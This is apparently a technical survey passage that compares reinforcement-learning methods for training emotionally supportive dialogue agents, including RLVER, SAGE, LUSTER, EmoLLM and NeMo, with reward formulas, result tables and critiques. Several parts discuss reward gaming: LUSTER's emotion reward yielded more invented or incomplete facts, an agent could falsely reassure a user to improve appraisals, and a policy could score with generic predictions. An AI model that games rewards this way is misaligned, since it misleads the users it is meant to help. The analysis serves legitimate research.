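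The improvement carried over to the new simulator, but the average conversation still left the user slightly worse off than at the start, since zero on EIBench is the user's starting state and these figures are presumably multiplied by 100. EIBench also covers situations unlike RLVER's, such as repairing a relationship, but the score for emotional support alone was even lower (−34.27 after training, up from −43.30). Three annotators who read the conversations without knowing which system was which rated them more favorably, giving the starting model 2.3 out of 4 and the trained one 3.0.

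### Thinking before replying

Two of the trained models in the table had to write out their thoughts before each reply, and any output that broke the required format received a reward of zero. Thinking added 17.5 points to the benchmark score with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO.

Wang and colleagues print two conversations with the same simulated user, one for a PPO model with thinking and one for a PPO model without it. The user's idea was poorly received in a meeting, and their hidden intention is to get sincere praise and feel that the agent is determined to support them. The thinking model writes that the user needs "direct, sincere encouragement" and then praises the courage it took to speak up. The model without thinking offers to help rewrite the proposal. When the user says that it would feel better to hear someone believe in them, this model offers more plans for improving the pitch and postpones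 the encouragement until the material is ready. The two conversations fit a broader pattern in judge-model ratings, where the thinking model scored higher on empathy and identifying the core problem, and the other model scored higher on practical solutions.

It's less clear that thinking itself made the difference, because the two sets of instructions also differ in other ways. The version with thinking tells the model to consider emotionally intelligent strategies. The version without it asks for brief, casual messages with interjections, and brevity could easily lower the score from a user who wants deep empathy. A fairer test would have kept the style advice the same in both.

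### PPO against GRPO

Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives more stable gains, while PPO can reach higher peak performance. In the main table, GRPO scores higher without thinking (68.3 to 61.7), and PPO scores higher with it (79.2 to 72.0).

GRPO might be steadier because it compared four conversations per scenario, while PPO ran only one and relied on its value function. But the comparison therefore changes both the algorithm and the number of conversations per scenario.

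The evidence for the claim about PPO's ceiling is weaker. Wang and colleagues tracked scores on 30 of the test scenarios during training. On these, GRPO with thinking reached 83.8, the highest score of any version, and PPO with thinking reached 79.7. Elsewhere in the paper, GRPO with thinking scores 77.7, not 72.0. Wei and colleagues' three runs of the same GRPO method ended at 70.03, 72.23 and 73.76, so a gap of three or four points can arise by chance. The advantage of thinking under PPO is far too large to be explained this way, but another run could change how PPO and GRPO rank.

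### Easier and more demanding users

Wang and colleagues tested whether a tougher simulated user produces a better agent. They built a second version of the user that may not reveal its hidden intention at all and responds well only when the agent addresses that intention directly. The standard user often responds well to general encouragement, even when the encouragement doesn't address its intention.

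To measure the difference, they showed both versions the same conversations and replies. The standard user's score rose after 52.4% of the replies, and the demanding user's after 33.1%. A judge model also rated how openly the users expressed their feelings and needs, at 78.6% for the standard version and 63.6% for the demanding one. Then they trained with PPO on each:

| User in training | Thinking | Score with standard users | Score with demanding users |
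|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Demanding | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Demanding | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the demanding user gave worse results in every test, including those with demanding users, so the explanation cannot be that each agent does best with the kind of user it trained on. For the agent trained without thinking, training with the demanding user barely raised the score above the untrained model's 13.3.

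Wang and colleagues argue that a strict, reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. Before training, the model failed in 76% of conversations even with the standard user. If nearly every practice conversation ends with an emotion score close to zero, training has few good ones to reinforce. A side effect supports this explanation. The thinking model trained on demanding users got worse at offering solutions, probably because its conversations rarely got far enough for the user to welcome any.

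The table also shows that the best model scores almost 20 points lower when users insist on having their particular need met, so part of its headline score of 79.2 probably comes from warmth that would suit almost anyone. Even these demanding users are sincere, and S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can You Break RLVER?* that the benchmarks behind these results assume cooperative, honest users.

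#### Choosing users to match the agent

If the trouble with demanding users is that a weak agent never succeeds with them, the right difficulty should change as the agent improves. Wei and colleagues built this into training. They described 24 styles of user behavior by combining three levels of openness, two of emotional intensity and four of trust. For each style and type of need, they tracked *p*, the share of practice conversations in which the final emotion score reached a set threshold. The main part of a style's priority is

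priority = max(0, 1 − 2 × |p − ½|)

A style gets a priority of 1 if the agent succeeds with it half the time, 0.5 if the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, and 0 if the agent always or never succeeds. Rarely tried styles get a bonus, and a small share of the practice stays random so that no style disappears for good.

This raised the average SAGE score from 72.01 to 79.24 with the same number of practice conversations. Even the weakest of the three runs (78.11) beat the best RLVER-style run (73.76). Adding the 24 styles and choosing among them at random gave only 69.42, so variety didn't help by itself. These results fit Wang and colleagues' explanation well, but another complicates it: a seemingly similar method, which favored scenarios where rewards varied most between attempts, reached only 68.51.

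One of the printed conversations shows that agreeing with the user does not always raise the emotion score. A 23-year-old illustrator complains that her partner dismisses her art. Her hidden need is recognition as an artist and help in reflecting on what she expects from the relationship. The RLVER-trained agent takes her side and tells her that her partner is "a waste of you", and her score falls from 40 to 10. Wei and colleagues' agent acknowledges the work she put into her art and asks what it means to her, and her score reaches 98.

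SAGE can penalize an agent for joining in a user's anger, at least when the user's hidden intention calls for something else. In about one in eight training scenarios, however, the hidden intention is to have someone agree that the user isn't at fault, and joining in the anger could well be rewarded.

### Rewarding a reply for beating its alternatives

An emotion score given only at the end of a dialogue doesn't show which replies helped and which hurt. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin et al., 2025) describes a system called LUSTER, in which each reply is scored separately by comparing it with other replies the agent could have given at the same point. LUSTER finds restaurants, hotels and trains, so its users mostly want information and bookings rather than comfort.

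At each turn the policy writes six candidate replies. A user simulator reacts to each of them with a message and one of seven emotions, such as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral. The program counts a positive emotion as +1, neutral as 0 and a negative one as −1. The **emotion advantage** of a reply is then

emotion advantage = (emotion value − mean of the six) ÷ standard deviation of the six

This is GRPO's formula applied to single replies, although Feng and colleagues pass the result to PPO as a reward. One of the six replies, chosen at random, continues the conversation. If all six get the same emotion value, the standard deviation is zero and the program discards them.

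Suppose that, of six replies to a friendly user, two get +1, three get 0 and one gets −1. The mean is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.69, so a neutral reaction (0) normalizes to −0.24. If the user is instead furious about a lost booking, and five replies get −1 and one gets 0, the mean is −0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the same neutral reaction normalizes to +2.24. As with a reward for change, the agent is not penalized for meeting an angry user.

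As in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a mistake. The +2.24 might only mean that the simulator picked the wrong emotion. This could happen often, since the simulator's emotion predictions have a macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that weights each emotion equally) of 0.52 out of 1.

#### Happier users, fewer completed tasks

Feng and colleagues combined the emotion advantage with a reward for completing the task. The task reward subtracts one point per turn, then adds 80 for success or subtracts 40 for failure. Two learned value functions turn this reward into an advantage for each turn. The combined reward is 0.1 times this task advantage plus the emotion advantage.

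Each version was tested in 3,000 simulated conversations. Sentiment, which ranges from −1 to +1, is the average emotion value over the user's turns. The error rate measures how often a reply leaves out facts the agent had planned to convey or makes up others.

| Version (Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters) | Task success | Sentiment | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion component | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
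| Learned emotion labels from examples | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| + emotion reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| + success reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| + both rewards (LUSTER) | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The emotion reward produced the happiest simulated users in the table, as intended. But those users completed their tasks less often than any others, and the agent's replies contained more factual errors. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can raise the simulator's emotion score even when its information is incomplete or invented. The emotion advantage covers only the next message, so it misses the frustration a user would presumably feel later, for example after missing a train because of a friendly but wrong answer.

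The result doesn't hold for every model. In a repeat of the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a weaker starting model, the emotion reward alone raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%. Using both rewards again gave the highest success (51.2%), but sentiment was then lower than with either reward alone. Rewarding emotion can therefore damage task performance, though it doesn't always, and the emotion score doesn't show when it does.

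The success reward produced the main gain when both rewards were used. Adding the emotion advantage to it raised success from 56.9% to 58.0% and sentiment from 0.339 to 0.352.

Feng and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to carry out booking tasks with the finished system. About 100 people used each version.

| Version | Users who said they got everything they needed | Sentiment afterwards (1 to 5) |
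|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop (an earlier emotional system) | 82.6% | 3.86 |
| LUSTER without emotion or reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 4.05 |
| LUSTER | 90.9% | 4.22 |

The crowdworkers themselves rated LUSTER highest on both measures. Its lead over EmoLoop is statistically significant. Comparing it with the plain version would isolate the effect of the new training, but Feng and colleagues don't report that LUSTER's lead there is significant. Even that comparison couldn't separate the effect of the emotion advantage from that of the success reward, because the crowdworkers didn't try a version with only one of them.

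In the logs, LUSTER asked clarifying questions in 72.7% of conversations, against 53.1% for the plain version, and ended more of them warmly (22.2% against 10.2%). Asking more questions was sensible because these crowdworkers typed requests like "Train day sunday", which were shorter than the simulator's usual ones. But LUSTER sometimes asked unnecessary questions. When one user who already had all the information wrote "ok cool thanks!", it asked what day they would like to travel.

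## Predicting how the user appraises the situation

The woman who wants to resign could have an emotion score of 40 because she is furious with her manager, ashamed of herself, or afraid for her career, and each of these calls for a different reply. *EmoLLM*, a system from March 2026, therefore requires its policy to work out how the user appraises the situation before it names an emotion or writes a reply.

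### The same event, different emotions

According to appraisal theory, people's emotions come from how they appraise an event, not directly from the event. *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions* (Lazarus, 1993) describes the experiments that helped lead Lazarus to this view in the 1960s. His team played people a recorded introduction and then showed them a distressing film, such as one of bloody accidents in a woodworking shop. Introductions that denied anyone was hurt, or encouraged a detached interest, markedly lowered viewers' reported distress, heart rate and skin conductance, while introductions that stressed the pain raised them.

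In another of his examples, two spouses have the same argument. One feels slighted, and the other sees the marriage at risk. By Lazarus's own list of themes the first should be angry and the second anxious, although the printed text has them the other way round. Four of the themes could fit the refused promotion (the thoughts in the last column are invented):

| Emotion | Theme | What the woman might think |
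|---|---|---|
| Anger | A demeaning offense against me and mine | "They know what I do here and passed me over anyway." |
| Anxiety | Facing an uncertain, existential threat | "I may have no future in this company." |
| Shame | Failing to live up to an ego-ideal | "I wasn't good enough." |
| Sadness | An irrevocable loss | "That was my last chance at the job." |

In Lazarus's account, the user gets angry only if she feels thwarted and demeaned, holds someone responsible, and believes that this person could have acted otherwise. If she learned that a hiring freeze had left her manager no choice, her anger at the manager should fade, though it might shift to someone else. Lazarus (1991), in *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, also distinguishes appraisal from knowledge. A colleague could know every fact about the refusal and feel nothing because he has no stake in it.

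Other theorists divide the evaluation differently. Ortony, Clore and Collins (2022), in *The cognitive structure of emotions*, sort emotions by whether the person is judging an event against their goals, an action against their standards, or an object against their tastes. Klaus Scherer proposes a fixed sequence of checks, which *The role of interest in the transmission of social values* quotes as four questions: how relevant is the event, what are its consequences, how well can the person cope with them, and what does the event mean for the person's self-concept and social norms?

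Ellsworth and Scherer (2003) compared several of these lists in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* and found that the lists overlap a good deal. They argue that fear and anger can't be told apart by how unpleasant and how agitated a person feels. Judgments about responsibility and control separate them better, and also distinguish kinds of anger. Someone who feels firmly in control and thinks another person has broken a norm may enjoy righteous indignation, while someone who is losing control may feel desperate rage.

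Theorists still disagree about whether appraisals cause emotions or are part of them. If appraisals are part of emotions, a model that predicts an appraisal also predicts part of the emotion.

### Why reward the appraisal

A predicted appraisal is more useful to the agent than a score of 40, because it suggests what to address. It can also separate cases where the same relief has different consequences. Lazarus reports that distancing helps students who can only wait for their grades. Students who distance themselves from an exam they should be studying for also feel less distress, but they stop preparing and do badly. An emotion score would rise in both cases. A user model that tracked whether the student could still affect the result might distinguish them. Bo and colleagues' agent NeMo makes a related distinction by balancing emotional relief against cognitive growth.

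Appraisals can also be manipulated. In the film experiments, viewers calmed down when they heard in a recording that the accidents were staged. An agent could tell the woman that she'll easily find a better job by Monday. She would then feel able to cope with resigning, even if she wasn't, and a reward for improved appraisals would reinforce the reply unless the reward also depended on the reply's accuracy.

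### EmoLLM's graph

EmoLLM's developers, at Emory University, have the policy fill in five items before it replies. Arrows between the items specify what each one should depend on:

facts + needs → appraisal → emotion

facts + needs + appraisal + emotion → strategy → reply

For the resignation example, the policy might write:

- **Facts:** Her employer refused her a promotion. She wants to send an angry resignation email tonight. A bonus is due next month.
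- **Needs:** Recognition for her work, some control over what happens next, and an income.
- **Appraisal:** The refusal blocks an important goal. She holds her manager responsible and considers the decision unfair. She can't reverse it, but she can decide whether and when to leave.
- **Emotion:** Anger.
- **Strategy:** Acknowledge the anger, then separate the decision to leave from the timing of the email.

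This leads to something like reply B, which acknowledges her anger and mentions the bonus. If she blamed herself instead, she would feel shame, and a good strategy would address the self-blame before the bonus.

In the graph, the facts can affect the emotion only through the appraisal. But the policy is an ordinary language model that writes the items out as text. Her words "angry resignation email" are still in its input when it writes the emotion, so it could name anger without using the appraisal. The developers caution that the written reasoning may not faithfully explain how the model decides.

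The model started as Qwen3-8B and was trained in two stages. In the first, it learned from emotional-support conversations annotated with short notes on facts, needs, appraisals and emotions, then imitated completed graphs, as well as plain replies for turns that don't need a graph. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO in simulated conversations of up to eight turns. One model, gpt-5-mini, served as teacher, simulated user and judge. The scenarios covered emotional support, technical help, medical questions and peer review of machine-learning papers.

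*CARE* (2025) also trains a model to reason through four set steps before comforting someone. The reward depends on the format of the output, whether all the steps appear in order, and whether the planned strategy matches the label in the dataset. A policy could get the maximum reward without predicting how the user would react.

### Predicting the effect of a reply

EmoLLM adds a step called *reverse-perspective reasoning*, in which the policy takes the user's role and writes a prediction of how its own reply would change the user's needs, appraisal and emotion. It can predict up to three steps ahead by using each prediction as input to the next. The judge scores the final prediction. After training, the policy replies without this reasoning.

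The paper describes the order of the prediction and the reply in two ways. The method section puts the prediction after the reply, but the printed training prompt puts it first and lets the policy use it to revise its strategy. In the second order, the prediction can improve the reply directly as well as through the reward.

For reply A, which applauds the resignation, the policy might predict that the woman feels recognized, sees quitting tonight as justified and within her power, and is excited. For reply B, it might predict that she still wants recognition, sees a reason to wait, and is angry but less rushed.

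#### How the rewards add up

The judge gives four scores at every turn, and these combine as

*r* = λ₁ · reliability + λ₂ · graph quality + λ₃ · reverse perspective − λ₄ · overthinking

Each λ is a weight. The reward for the whole conversation adds a fifth term:

*R* = sum of *r* over all turns + λ₅ · emotional change

The numbers below are invented. They assume a conversation of one turn, weights of 1, and scales on which a full mark is 1.

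| Term | What it measures | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the reply is factually and logically consistent with the conversation | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Graph quality | Whether the facts are grounded, the needs and appraisal plausible, and the emotion and strategy fitting | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reverse perspective | Whether the predicted change in the user is plausible, fits the conversation and matches the strategy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
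| Overthinking | Whether the policy used the graph or looked ahead needlessly | 0 | 0 |
| Emotional change | The user's predicted emotional state at the end minus that at the start | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | | **2.90** | **2.85** |

Reply A scores slightly higher because it cheers her up more. If reliability counted double, reply B would win by 3.75 to 3.70. GRPO can magnify gaps this small, so the weights matter a great deal, but the paper doesn't report them. The number of turns also matters, because over eight turns the judge awards 24 positive scores for reliability, graph quality and reverse perspective, while the emotional change counts only once.

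It also isn't clear which outputs GRPO compares. The formulas compare whole conversations from the same opening, while the training settings describe groups of four candidate replies at each turn. If GRPO compares replies, the paper doesn't explain how the emotional change, which is known only at the end of the conversation, affects each reply's advantage.

#### A plausible prediction is not a good outcome

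The reverse-perspective score doesn't measure whether the user benefits. Both predictions in the resignation example score 0.90 because both are believable. Only the emotional-change term compares how the woman ends up feeling. A correct prediction that a reply will hurt someone could earn a high reverse-perspective score.

The developers give an example in which a user with a deadline tomorrow has just received another request for revisions and feels like shutting down. The candidate reply tells the user to make a checklist and finish one section at a time. The policy predicts that the user may feel even more pressured, and that a better reply would first acknowledge the stress and then suggest one small step. According to the developers, reverse-perspective reasoning gives such a reply a lower reward. But the prediction is sensible, so two of the judge's three criteria (psychological plausibility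 and consistency with the conversation) should raise the prediction's score. Only the third could lower it, because the policy had planned to calm the user first and its reply did the opposite.

That third criterion may be useful because it discourages replies that the policy predicts will defeat its plan, but it doesn't protect against a bad plan. If the plan is to support the resignation and the policy predicts that the woman will feel supported, the plan and the prediction match even if the plan is bad.

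The judge could also check the prediction more directly by comparing it with the user's next message, which the simulator writes after each candidate reply, but the criteria for this score don't include that comparison. A policy could therefore score well with safe predictions that fit almost any conversation, such as that the user will feel somewhat heard but still worried.

### How much looking ahead guarantees

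The developers support looking further ahead with a theorem. Suppose each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is between 0 and 1, and no single reward is larger than R_max in either direction. The true value of a reply is the expected sum of all these discounted rewards. If we add up only the first *n* of them, the error is at most

γⁿ · R_max ÷ (1 − γ)

The error is the discounted sum of the rewards from step *n* onward. Each reward is at most R_max before discounting, so the error is at most R_max · (γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …), which equals the expression above.

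The theorem is correct, but its guarantee is weak for the short lookahead in EmoLLM. With γ = 0.9 and *n* = 3, the error could be as large as 7.29 R_max, while the largest possible value of any reply is 10 R_max. Looking one step ahead gives a bound of 9 R_max, so two more steps don't tighten it much. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the largest possible value would take 22 steps. The eight-turn limit helps a little, but at the first turn the lookahead still leaves at most 2.99 R_max out of 5.70 R_max uncounted, which is more than half.

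The theorem also describes a different calculation from EmoLLM's. The theorem adds up real rewards over *n* steps, with the agent choosing a new action at each. In EmoLLM's lookahead, the agent makes no new replies after the first, and the judge gives one plausibility score to the last predicted state. The theorem also leaves out prediction errors, which the developers acknowledge accumulate as the lookahead gets longer.

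In their experiments on emotional support, looking three steps ahead gave a higher success rate and more empathic replies than looking one step ahead, and the gains from looking further were smaller. This is decent evidence for a short lookahead in this setup. It doesn't show that the theorem explains the improvement, since writing more predictions also gives the policy more reasoning to draw on.

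### Results

The developers tested the models on 100 new scenarios in each of the four domains. A conversation counts as a success if a judge model decides that it reached a satisfactory emotional resolution. These are the results for emotional support, with Qwen3-8B as the starting point throughout:

| Version | Success | User's final state (1 to 5) | Empathy of replies (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
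| Before training | 88.7% | 4.58 | 3.84 |
| Prompted to fill in the graph, no training | 91.0% | 4.67 | 4.10 |
| RLVER | 91.1% | 4.74 | 4.10 |
| PERM, which rewards empathy and helpfulness | 91.8% | 4.79 | 4.28 |
| EmoLLM | 92.1% | 4.86 | 4.92 |

Most of the differences are small. EmoLLM's success rate is only 0.3 percentage points higher than PERM's, or about one conversation in 300, and the developers trained each model only once. Prompting the untrained model to fill in the graph produced about two thirds of EmoLLM's gain in success rate. The clear improvement is in empathy, where EmoLLM scores well above every other entry in the table.

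EmoLLM did not beat existing approaches on every measure, although its developers write that it consistently outperforms them. PERM left users in a slightly better final state on technical help (4.20 to 4.17) and medical questions (4.10 to 4.08), and it needed fewer turns on technical help. EmoLLM's largest lead in success rate was on peer review, at 96.2% against 88.3%.

The team also ranked conversations from three models without knowing which model produced each one. Over 25 scenarios per domain, EmoLLM's average rank was between 1.43 and 1.48, ahead of ordinary fine-tuning at about 2.0 and the starting model at about 2.5. The developers describe this as a small internal check, not a formal human evaluation.

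#### Removing parts of the system

The developers also trained versions without the graph and without the reverse-perspective rewards. The table shows the user's final emotional state on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Emotional support | Technical help | Medical questions | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.58 | 4.13 | 3.95 | 3.79 |
| Without the graph | 4.52 | 3.91 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
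| Without reverse-perspective rewards | 4.61 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.99 |
| Full EmoLLM | 4.86 | 4.17 | 4.08 | 4.21 |

When trained without the reverse-perspective rewards, the model left users worse off on technical and medical questions than the untrained model did. Its success in emotional support also fell to 87.2%, below the untrained model's 88.7%. So these rewards seem to matter, even though they measure plausibility.

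One possible explanation is that writing the predictions helps the policy choose better replies, whatever score the predictions get. The printed prompts include a mode for ablations (tests that remove one component) in which the policy doesn't write predictions. If the developers used that mode here, they removed both the predictions and the reward for them. Keeping the predictions and dropping only their score would separate the effect of writing them from the effect of the reward.

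#### Factual accuracy

In LUSTER, the booking agent described earlier, a reward for emotion alone made replies less accurate. EmoLLM's accuracy improved.

| Version | Emotional support | Technical help | Medical questions | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.4% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| After the first stage | 72.3% | 87.5% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| Full EmoLLM | 80.3% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 86.7% |

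Training the model to write the graph lowered its accuracy on medical questions by 11 points, and reinforcement learning then raised it above its original level. The most likely reason for the recovery, which the developers partly acknowledge, is that the reward includes a term for reliability. They didn't train a version without that term, so we can't tell from the results whether the graph or the reverse-perspective step also protects accuracy.

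### How well language models infer appraisals

None of these tests checks whether the appraisals in EmoLLM's graph match those of a real person. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) ran that kind of check on six other models. It asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent emotional event and explain how they saw it. They then rated 22 statements about the event, such as "This situation is under my control", and reported their emotions. For 500 of the stories, five strangers each read the text and answered the same questions as if they were the writer. The models did the same.

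The strangers' ratings had an average error of 0.389, apparently as a fraction of the scale. PsyLLM (0.349), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.357) and GPT-5.2 (0.365) did better, and three other models did worse. PsyLLM is a counseling model built, like EmoLLM, on Qwen3-8B, so a small model can match human readers at this task.

But human readers aren't very good at predicting how the user appraises the situation. An error of 0.349 is about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. If people's answers were spread evenly over the five options, always choosing the middle one would do about as well.

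The models had the most trouble with accountability, control and certainty, and did better on whether an event mattered to the person. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) found a similar weakness with scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. All of the models in that study connected emotions with whether events helped a player's goals, but they struggled to connect emotions with who was responsible. This is a problem for EmoLLM's graph because blame and control distinguish the angry version of the resigning woman from the ashamed or frightened one.

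Writing out an appraisal first can make a model's predictions worse. When Sun and colleagues gave models the writer's own explanation of how they saw the event, the models predicted the 22 ratings better. Most models predicted them worse when working from explanations they had generated themselves. GPT-5.2's score for identifying negative emotions (F1, where 1 is perfect) also fell from 0.63 to 0.53. The models' explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion, which may have misled them.

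EmoLLM uses the same sequence, an appraisal followed by an emotion. Its training may avoid the problem, since the six models in *CAREBench* had not been trained for that task. However, the graph-quality score rewards a plausible appraisal and an emotion that fits it. If the policy wrongly infers that the woman blames her manager and then infers anger, it could still get a full score.

Individual differences are even harder to predict. Sun and colleagues tested whether four open models could predict which of the 22 statements a story's readers would disagree about most. The models picked the right statement 3 to 5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for guessing. Adding a description of a reader's background and personality didn't reliably help.

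Sun and colleagues asked the writers simple questions, such as who or what they felt was most responsible, and the explanations they gave improved the models' predictions. In a conversation, an agent could ask the woman the same question before deciding whether she is angry or ashamed, though none of EmoLLM's five reward terms specifically rewards it for finding out.

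## Needs that change during a conversation, and credit for each reply

Suppose the woman who wants to resign says that she is furious with her manager. At first she wants someone to acknowledge her anger. Half an hour later she still blames him, but she has calmed down and wants to know what quitting before the bonus would cost her. A reply that suited her at the start would now waste her time.

A *support need* is what a user wants from a reply at a given moment, such as comfort or help with thinking. RLVER's simulated users keep the same hidden intention throughout a conversation. Bo and colleagues argue that needs shift from turn to turn. Advice that comes too early can make an upset person defensive, and comfort is no longer enough once the person is ready to act. In November 2026, they introduced a simulator, MindFlow, and a training method that uses it, NeMo, both meant to follow these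 shifts.

### Why fixed weights fail

A reward could add up two predicted gains, how much better the woman feels and how much better she understands and can handle her situation. In an invented example, a comforting reply gains 8 points on the first and none on the second, and a practical reply gains the reverse. If the weights are fixed, any weighting that favors comfort at the start also favors it at the end, and equal weights always produce a tie.

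If the weights start at 0.8 for emotion and 0.2 for thinking, comfort earns 6.4 and practical help 1.6. If the weights later move to 0.24 and 0.76, comfort earns 1.9 and practical help 6.1.

A simulator can also represent a changing need through the user's reactions. If early advice annoys her, its emotional gain is negative, so the reward may penalize it even with fixed weights. Changing the weights matters most when two replies would help in different ways and the better one depends on which kind of help she needs more. MindFlow uses both changing weights and simulated reactions.

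### MindFlow's simulated user

Each MindFlow user has an emotional state and a cognitive state. The emotional state consists of valence, from −1 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), and arousal, from 0 (calm or flat) to 1 (highly agitated). The cognitive state is a text with two parts, the user's appraisal of the problem and their plan for coping with it.

#### The arousal curve

The weights depend on arousal. Bo and colleagues assume that people are most open to help with thinking at some moderate level of arousal, and less open above or below it. Each user has a personal optimum, *a*, and a number *d* that controls how sharply openness falls away from it. These define a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1:

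α = 1 + *a* · *d*

β = 1 + (1 − *a*) · *d*

cognitive weight = height of the curve at the current arousal ÷ its maximum height

emotional weight = 1 − cognitive weight

With *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 4, both α and β are 3, and the height of the curve is proportional to *x*²(1 − *x*)². This product is 0.0256 at an arousal of 0.8 and 0.0625 at the peak, where arousal is 0.5. At 0.8, the cognitive weight is therefore 0.0256 ÷ 0.0625, or about 0.41, and the emotional weight, which represents the need for comfort, is about 0.59. At 0.9, the emotional weight rises to about 0.87 and the cognitive weight falls to about 0.13. At 0.5, the cognitive weight is 1 and the emotional weight is 0.

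The formula's curve is symmetrical, so an arousal of 0.2 gives the same weights as 0.8, and the formula assigns a relaxed user as much need for comfort as an agitated one. That makes sense when low arousal means the user is numb or withdrawn, but less sense when the user has calmed down. The formula also doesn't include valence, so a delighted user and a panicking one can get the same weights.

#### The fast and slow updates

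After each reply, MindFlow updates its model of the user in two steps, loosely based on the idea that people have a quick gut reaction and then think it over.

The fast step checks whether the reply offers the right kind of support. A language model receives the user's current need (empathy, a solution or a mixture) and labels the reply as aligned, mismatched or harmful. For a user who needs empathy, a reply is mismatched if empathy isn't its main part or if it presses a question the user has refused to answer. A reply that applauds the resignation could easily pass, because these rules don't check whether the support is wise.

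The slow step takes the conversation into account. A language model may revise the user's appraisal and plan, but only within a set limit, which can be anywhere from no change to a complete reframing. A second prompt sets how strongly valence and arousal should move. A third compares the states before and after, and scores the change in emotion and in cognition from −10 to +10. The last prompt generates the user's next message.

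Bo and colleagues give an example in which the user can't get through to a withdrawn young man. The agent validates the user's distress and suggests listening before giving advice. The fast step finds a match. The user's arousal falls from 0.549 to 0.499, which raises the cognitive weight from 0.287 to 0.391. The emotional score rises from 43 to 48 and the cognitive score from 42 to 43. The user asks how to raise the subject without applying pressure.

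Over six turns of that conversation, the emotional weight falls from 0.800 to 0.242 and the agent moves from validation to practical tips. However, the user thanks the agent for listing signs such as "wandering eyes" one turn before the agent lists them. Either the printed turns are out of order or the simulated user reacted to advice it hadn't received.

MindFlow's fast step is based on the assumption that support works best when it matches the user's need. An agent that learns to match needs should therefore do well in MindFlow even if the assumption is false for real people, so a high score there can't confirm it.

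### How NeMo turns this into a reward

NeMo trains on single moments from stored conversations. It simulates one to three turns for each of the policy's four candidate replies, starting from the same mental state, and GRPO compares the resulting rewards. The gain on each side is the score after those turns minus the score before them. EmoLLM's policy generates its own prediction of the user's reaction, whereas NeMo gets the reaction by running the simulator.

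Suppose the woman's emotional score is 40. Applause raises it to 50 after one turn, but by the second turn she has started to worry about money and it has fallen to 44. Mentioning the bonus raises it to only 43 after one turn, but to 52 after two. If NeMo looked one turn ahead, applause would score higher, with a gain of 10 points against 3. Looking two turns ahead, mentioning the bonus scores higher, with a gain of 12 points against 4. In the experiments, two turns worked better than one or three. Bo and colleagues suggest that a longer simulation adds noise from later replies. Two turns is still short, so a bonus that she would lose next month affects the reward only if the simulated user's replies take that loss into account.

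#### Combining the two gains

NeMo combines the gains by one of two rules:

- If both gains have the same sign, or one is zero, it multiplies each gain by the weight from the arousal curve and adds them.
- If one gain is positive and the other negative, it gives each a weight of 0.5.

With the arousal weights from the example above (0.59 for emotion and 0.41 for cognition), a reply that gains 10 on emotion and loses 6 on cognition would get a reward of about +3.4. Because the signs differ, NeMo uses equal weights instead and gives it 5 − 3 = +2. The reward is still positive, so the improvement in emotion still compensates for the harm to cognition, although Bo and colleagues write that the equal-weight rule prevents this. In an appendix, they say more cautiously that the rule limits such trade-offs.

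The smaller reward can still change what the policy learns. Suppose another candidate gains 3 on both sides, so it earns 3 under either set of weights. It beats the lopsided reply 3 to 2 under equal weights, but would have lost 3 to 3.4 under the arousal weights.

But the rule can also make things worse. Suppose a very upset user has weights of 0.8 for emotion and 0.2 for cognition, and a reply gains 10 on cognition but loses 6 on emotion. The arousal weights would penalize the reply (2 − 4.8 = −2.8). Equal weights would reward it (5 − 3 = +2), although it is the premature advice that Bo and colleagues wanted to discourage. MindFlow's fast step may make that combination rare, since it would often mark such a reply as a mismatch.

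#### Results in MindFlow

All the versions below start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Bo and colleagues tested them on 100 new MindFlow users, in conversations of up to ten turns.

| Version | Cognitive | Emotional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.69 | 61.12 | 58.91 |
| RLVER | 59.81 | 73.95 | 66.88 |
| NeMo, imitation stage only | 64.42 | 82.55 | 73.48 |
| NeMo, arousal weights throughout | 64.71 | 80.89 | 72.80 |
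| NeMo, equal weights throughout | 65.12 | 83.89 | 74.51 |
| NeMo, rewarding only the next turn's change | 67.65 | 83.21 | 75.43 |
| NeMo | 69.31 | 88.86 | 79.09 |

NeMo averages 79.09, which is 12.21 points above RLVER's 66.88. The lead held when results were averaged over three training runs of each, with NeMo at 79.62 and RLVER at 67.39, and standard deviations below 1.

More than half of that lead came before any reinforcement learning. Bo and colleagues first gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the simulated user's hidden need and had it rewrite the policy's replies. They kept the rewrites that matched the need and trained the policy to imitate them, which alone brought the score to 73.48.

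The comparison of weighting rules supports the main idea less well. With the arousal weights applied throughout, the policy scored slightly lower after reinforcement learning than it had after the imitation stage (72.80). Equal weights did a little better, and only the combined rule produced a clear gain. Changing the weights with the user's need therefore helped only when a separate rule handled the conflicts.

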